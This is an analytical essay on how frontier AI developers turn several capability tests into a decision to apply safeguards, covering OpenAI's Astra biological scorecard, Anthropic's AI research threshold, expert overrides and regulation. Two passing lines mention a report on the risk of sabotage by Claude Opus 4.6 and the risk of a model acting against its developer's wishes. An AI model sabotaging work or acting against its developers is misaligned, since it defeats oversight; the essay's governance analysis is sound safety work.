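A confirming study often ends without a clear answer, so the rule needs a default for inconclusive results. Suppose the any-rule opens a review when at least one of the usual four tests is positive. Suppose also that for capable models, the study confirms the ability 70 percent of the time, is inconclusive 25 percent of the time and wrongly clears the model 5 percent of the time. For harmless models, it wrongly confirms the ability 2 percent of the time, is inconclusive 28 percent of the time and correctly clears the model 70 percent of the time.

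| An inconclusive result counts as | Misses a capable model | Trips for a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5% | 10% |
| Cleared | 30% | 0.7% |

With a 10 percent prior, treating the capability as confirmed is better whenever a miss is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The dangers that tripwires usually cover easily meet that condition.

Google and OpenAI already lean this way. Google says that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it will "mitigate accordingly", and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on the same basis. On a smaller scale, when OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

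A capability study takes weeks instead of minutes, but the same default can work. The precautions from the first stage stay in place, the launch waits, and the developer gets a fixed period to finish or repeat the study. If the result is still unclear at the deadline, the expensive safeguards apply until better evidence arrives. The deadline gives the developer a strong reason to get a clear answer, whereas allowing a launch after an inconclusive study would reward running a small or slow one.

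The rule should also define what evidence clears a model. An uplift trial with 20 participants may well find no statistically significant benefit from a model that doubles a novice's chance of success. A result should clear the model only if it is precise enough to rule out the level of help that the tripwire is meant to detect. Otherwise the study is inconclusive and the default applies.

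## Checking the rules AI developers now use

Frontier developers publish their frameworks and many of their test results, so an outsider can often check how a company used those results to reach its decision. A reviewer can start with five questions.

1. Did the developer choose the tests, the bounds and the scoring method before it saw the results? If not, it could have picked whichever gave the answer it wanted.
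2. Does a written rule state how many tests must fire, or which ones? Without one, the reviewer can check only whether the decision fits some reasonable rule.
3. What happens if a test breaks, runs late or becomes outdated? Dropping a test changes the rule, just as taking a sensor out of service does in a process plant.
4. Who can overrule the tests, and in which direction?
5. What does the developer have to do after a trip, and by when?

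The reviewer also needs the right version of the framework. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

### Astra's biological scorecard

OpenAI's biological tests of Astra suit this kind of check because the company published every score and bound. A model reaches the High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for this level. It reported both raw scores and adjusted scores, which count refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct.

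| Test | Bound | Raw score | Adjusted score | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | On both scores |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | On neither |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | Only when adjusted |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | On both scores |

Three of the four tests fire on adjusted scores, and OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. It also said the last two tests may be saturated and it might retire them. Retiring them would leave two tests, only one of which would fire, whichever scores OpenAI used.

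| Rule | Adjusted scores (3 of 4 fire) | Raw scores (2 of 4 fire) | Without the two tests that may go (1 of 2 fires) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | Trip | Trip | Trip |
| At least two must fire | Trip | Trip | No trip |
| At least three must fire | Trip | No trip | Can't trip |
| All-rule | No trip | No trip | No trip |

OpenAI's decision is inconsistent with the all-rule, but it fits a k of one, two or three. The system card gives the number of tests that fired but not the minimum required, so an outsider can't tell from it what OpenAI would have done if only two had fired.

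The any-rule and the all-rule each give the same answer in every column. The answers from the rules in between depend on how OpenAI handles refusals and retired tests, so a developer that adopts one of these rules has to specify how it handles both, as well as k.

When a model refuses questions, the adjusted scores are a better guide than the raw ones. Leaving out the refused questions instead, as SecureBio does, would give Astra about 60, 43, 86 and 57 percent on the four tests. Three of the four would still fire, so the count doesn't depend on the generous treatment of refusals.

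Retiring tests raises a harder problem. The two tests that OpenAI may retire are the only ones in the set that it labels as tests of tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that written instructions leave out. OpenAI thinks learning such skills is one of the main obstacles for novices. If it dropped both tests without replacing them, it would have much less evidence about that obstacle, and the lower count would not be new evidence about Astra.

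Suppose the two saturated tests carry no information, and the other two have the error rates of the earlier examples (80 percent detection and 10 percent false firing). With a 10 percent prior, if only one of those two fires, the probability of the capability is about 16 percent. Tripping is then worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false trip. So the precaution was reasonable even under these unfavourable assumptions. It was also less of a burden than a first trip would have been, since OpenAI was keeping High safeguards that were already in place.

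The bounds also need checking. Three approximate the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The tacit-knowledge bound is the score experts would get as a group by giving their most common answer to each question. A group usually outscores most of its members, so this bound is probably stricter than the others.

The expert samples were also small, with 36 people for the virology test, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one or two unusual participants could have moved that threshold by several points. Astra exceeded it by 12 points even on raw scores, which is somewhat reassuring.

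The one negative result is odd. Astra fell short of the expert bound on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published procedures, but beat the expert bound on TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that aren't available online. If both tests measure the same ability, one of the results is misleading, and a reviewer should ask OpenAI which.

### The Critical level, where every rule agrees

A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used four different tests for this level. The table gives Astra's best score on each, from either the ordinary or the helpful-only version.

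| Test | Score needed to fire | Astra's best score | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | 0.600 or more | 0.528 | No |
| SHP2 protein function | 0.60 or more | 0.40 | No |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | 0.75 or more | 0.45 | No |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | 9.40 or less | 12.58 | No |

No test fires, so even the any-rule doesn't trip. The result is the same whichever rule OpenAI prefers, and it depends entirely on the bounds. Lowering the first bound by 12 percent would make the any-rule trip, and OpenAI calls all four bounds preliminary. It surveyed 14 outside experts about the three newer tests and still found those bounds difficult to set. However, Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor on the first test, so there is no sign that scores are approaching that bound.

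OpenAI had just changed this set, replacing two older tests with three new ones, but it also published Astra's results on the old tests. Astra scored 0 percent on one, against a bound of 30 percent, and 11 percent on the other, against a bound of 90 percent. With the old tests included, Astra tripped none of the six. Every developer that changes its tests should report results on both sets once, because this takes little work and shows whether the change avoided a trip.

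All four tests concern biological design, which OpenAI regards as one of several bottlenecks at this level. They can show that Astra is below the level only if attackers cannot succeed without skill in biological design.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states how the conditions for it combine, but names no tests. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either of these is true:

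- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second condition has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would have had without significant help from AI (2a), and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration (2b). In circuit notation, the rule is 1 OR (2a AND 2b).

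Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the rate of progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them.

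Anthropic has had trouble applying this kind of threshold for some time. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

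Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and it has since revised this threshold twice. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not count as doubling the rate of progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing. The reason for the July change is that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway improvement, but the change excludes a case that some readers would have counted as meeting it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

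When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it reported that neither condition was met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as a group was low on 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just under the bound of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". No one can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2 percent, so a strict reading of the bound would have made the verdict depend on measurement error.

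In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the unredacted evidence. Four days later, according to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for its newest model, dated the day before the amended prospectus, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

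The two statements are compatible, because the second condition is about the company's pace and includes expected progress. Counting expected progress makes sense for an early warning, since benchmark results show acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. But a forecast is much harder for an outsider to check than a score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern, but the public still can't see most of the evidence for the verdict.

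The response to a tripped threshold is also loose. Under the policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It does not promise to stop development, but commits to a delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if all such competitors have strong safety measures that it can't yet match. Zinner reports that in November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

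### A threshold not crossed, with protections anyway

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers both, places the model below CB-2, the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

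These findings are consistent only because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. To cross it, a model must be able to substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to such weapons, and giving a capable team significant help isn't enough. Anthropic revised the definition on 26 May, two weeks before it published the card. A 2025 version of the policy had a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and the finding about Mythos 5 comes closer to that wording.

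The revision may well have improved the threshold, since Anthropic said it aimed to track the real threat better. But when a company redefines a threshold shortly before a close decision, it should publish the result under both definitions, as OpenAI did with its old and new tests.

Fable 5 also came with new classifiers, programs that detect risky requests, for biology and chemistry, which supplement Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Under the policy, Anthropic plans protections for a model that crosses CB-2 that are at least as strong as the existing ones and cover a wider range of uses. Fable 5 therefore seems to have received something close to these protections without being found to have crossed the threshold.

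Applying the safeguards anyway is a good way to handle a close call, because a mistaken verdict then does less harm. But after a trip, the policy also has Anthropic identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share advice on early detection with policymakers. Safeguards applied only as a precaution don't trigger that work.

Anthropic later reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic relies on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests are often more realistic than question sets, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

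### Fixed rules and expert judgement

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy required tests chosen in advance. The company then asked instead for a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or be triggered well before a model reaches the level that matters. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

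Astra's scorecard supports this. Two of the four High tests may be saturated, and whether one of them is triggered depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. Experts can give such tests less weight or exclude them, but a simple count gives them the same weight as sound tests.

Fixed rules also make shortfalls easier to find, as Anthropic's record illustrates. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some specified tasks, left out basic prompting techniques in some tests, and not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. It could identify them because the policy contained deadlines, named tasks and numbers. It responded in part by making the policy more flexible, which makes similar shortfalls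 harder to find.

Commercial pressure makes this worse. A company that wants to launch can nearly always find a reason to discount an awkward result, and the reason may be correct. If the rule is in writing, the company at least has to break it or change it openly. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in version 3.4, noting that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. In the long term, it would prefer third parties to judge developers' arguments.

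A developer can combine the two approaches by fixing a rule and limiting how experts may overrule it. Suppose the rule is 2-of-4, with the usual error rates, and an expert panel reviews all the other evidence. Suppose also that the panel recognises 80 percent of capable models and wrongly suspects 10 percent of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the tests' errors.

| Power to overrule the tests | Misses a capable model | Trips for a harmless model |
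|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| The panel may add a trip | 0.5% | 14.7% |
| The panel may cancel a trip | 22% | 0.5% |
| Two independent panels must agree to cancel a trip | 6.6% | 1.0% |

Whether the panel can add or cancel trips matters far more than how good its experts are. Misses fall by four-fifths if the panel can only add trips, but rise eightfold if it can cancel them, because a capable model is then missed if either of the two checks fails to catch it. With a 10 percent prior, a panel that can only add trips is better than no panel if a miss is more than about 39 times as bad as a spurious trip.

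Suppose that pressure to launch doubles the panel's chance of clearing a capable model, from 20 to 40 percent. The miss rate then rises from 0.5 to 1.1 percent if the panel can only add trips, and from 22 to 42 percent if it can cancel them. Requiring two panels helps only if they aren't under the same pressure, so at least one should come from outside the company.

A sensible rule would therefore let experts trigger the tripwire on their own judgement, but require written reasons and outside agreement to cancel a trip. They could still discard a broken test, as long as the developer replaced it or followed a fallback rule written beforehand.

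Anthropic gives its decision-makers more freedom. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk report, with no preset test result to overrule. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers.

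### What outside reviewers have found

Most reviewers have criticised the frameworks for vagueness. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about missing numbers and unclear decision authority concerns the first and fourth questions on the checklist. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. It also objected that the safeguards sections mostly don't set a level of assurance. That weakens the answer to the fifth question, because a developer can respond to a tripped threshold with safeguards of almost any strength.

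Reviews of Anthropic's policy focus on the commitments the company gave up in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on, and calls flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle.

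These critics were mainly judging the text of the frameworks. METR could examine private data behind one decision, and it reached a more specific finding, that the overall risk was low but a particular threshold might already have been crossed. A company that wants outsiders to trust its judgement should offer that kind of access, especially if it doesn't name its tests beforehand.

### Laws, codes and standards

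California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI do not appear to specify how many indicators must fire. The California law leaves the design of risk management to the companies. GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so a gap in the frameworks can easily carry over into regulation.

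A reviewer may have to read two documents for each company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the EU code, has separate parts on risk tiers, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and who is responsible. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for legal thresholds that differ from its own policy. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" could refer to either document, and the two might set different thresholds.

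A law should probably not set k, because the best value shifts as tests and models change. A regulator could instead borrow from the process-safety standard for industrial plants and require AI developers to write down their bounds, voting rule and rules for missing tests. The regulator could then check whether developers followed them.
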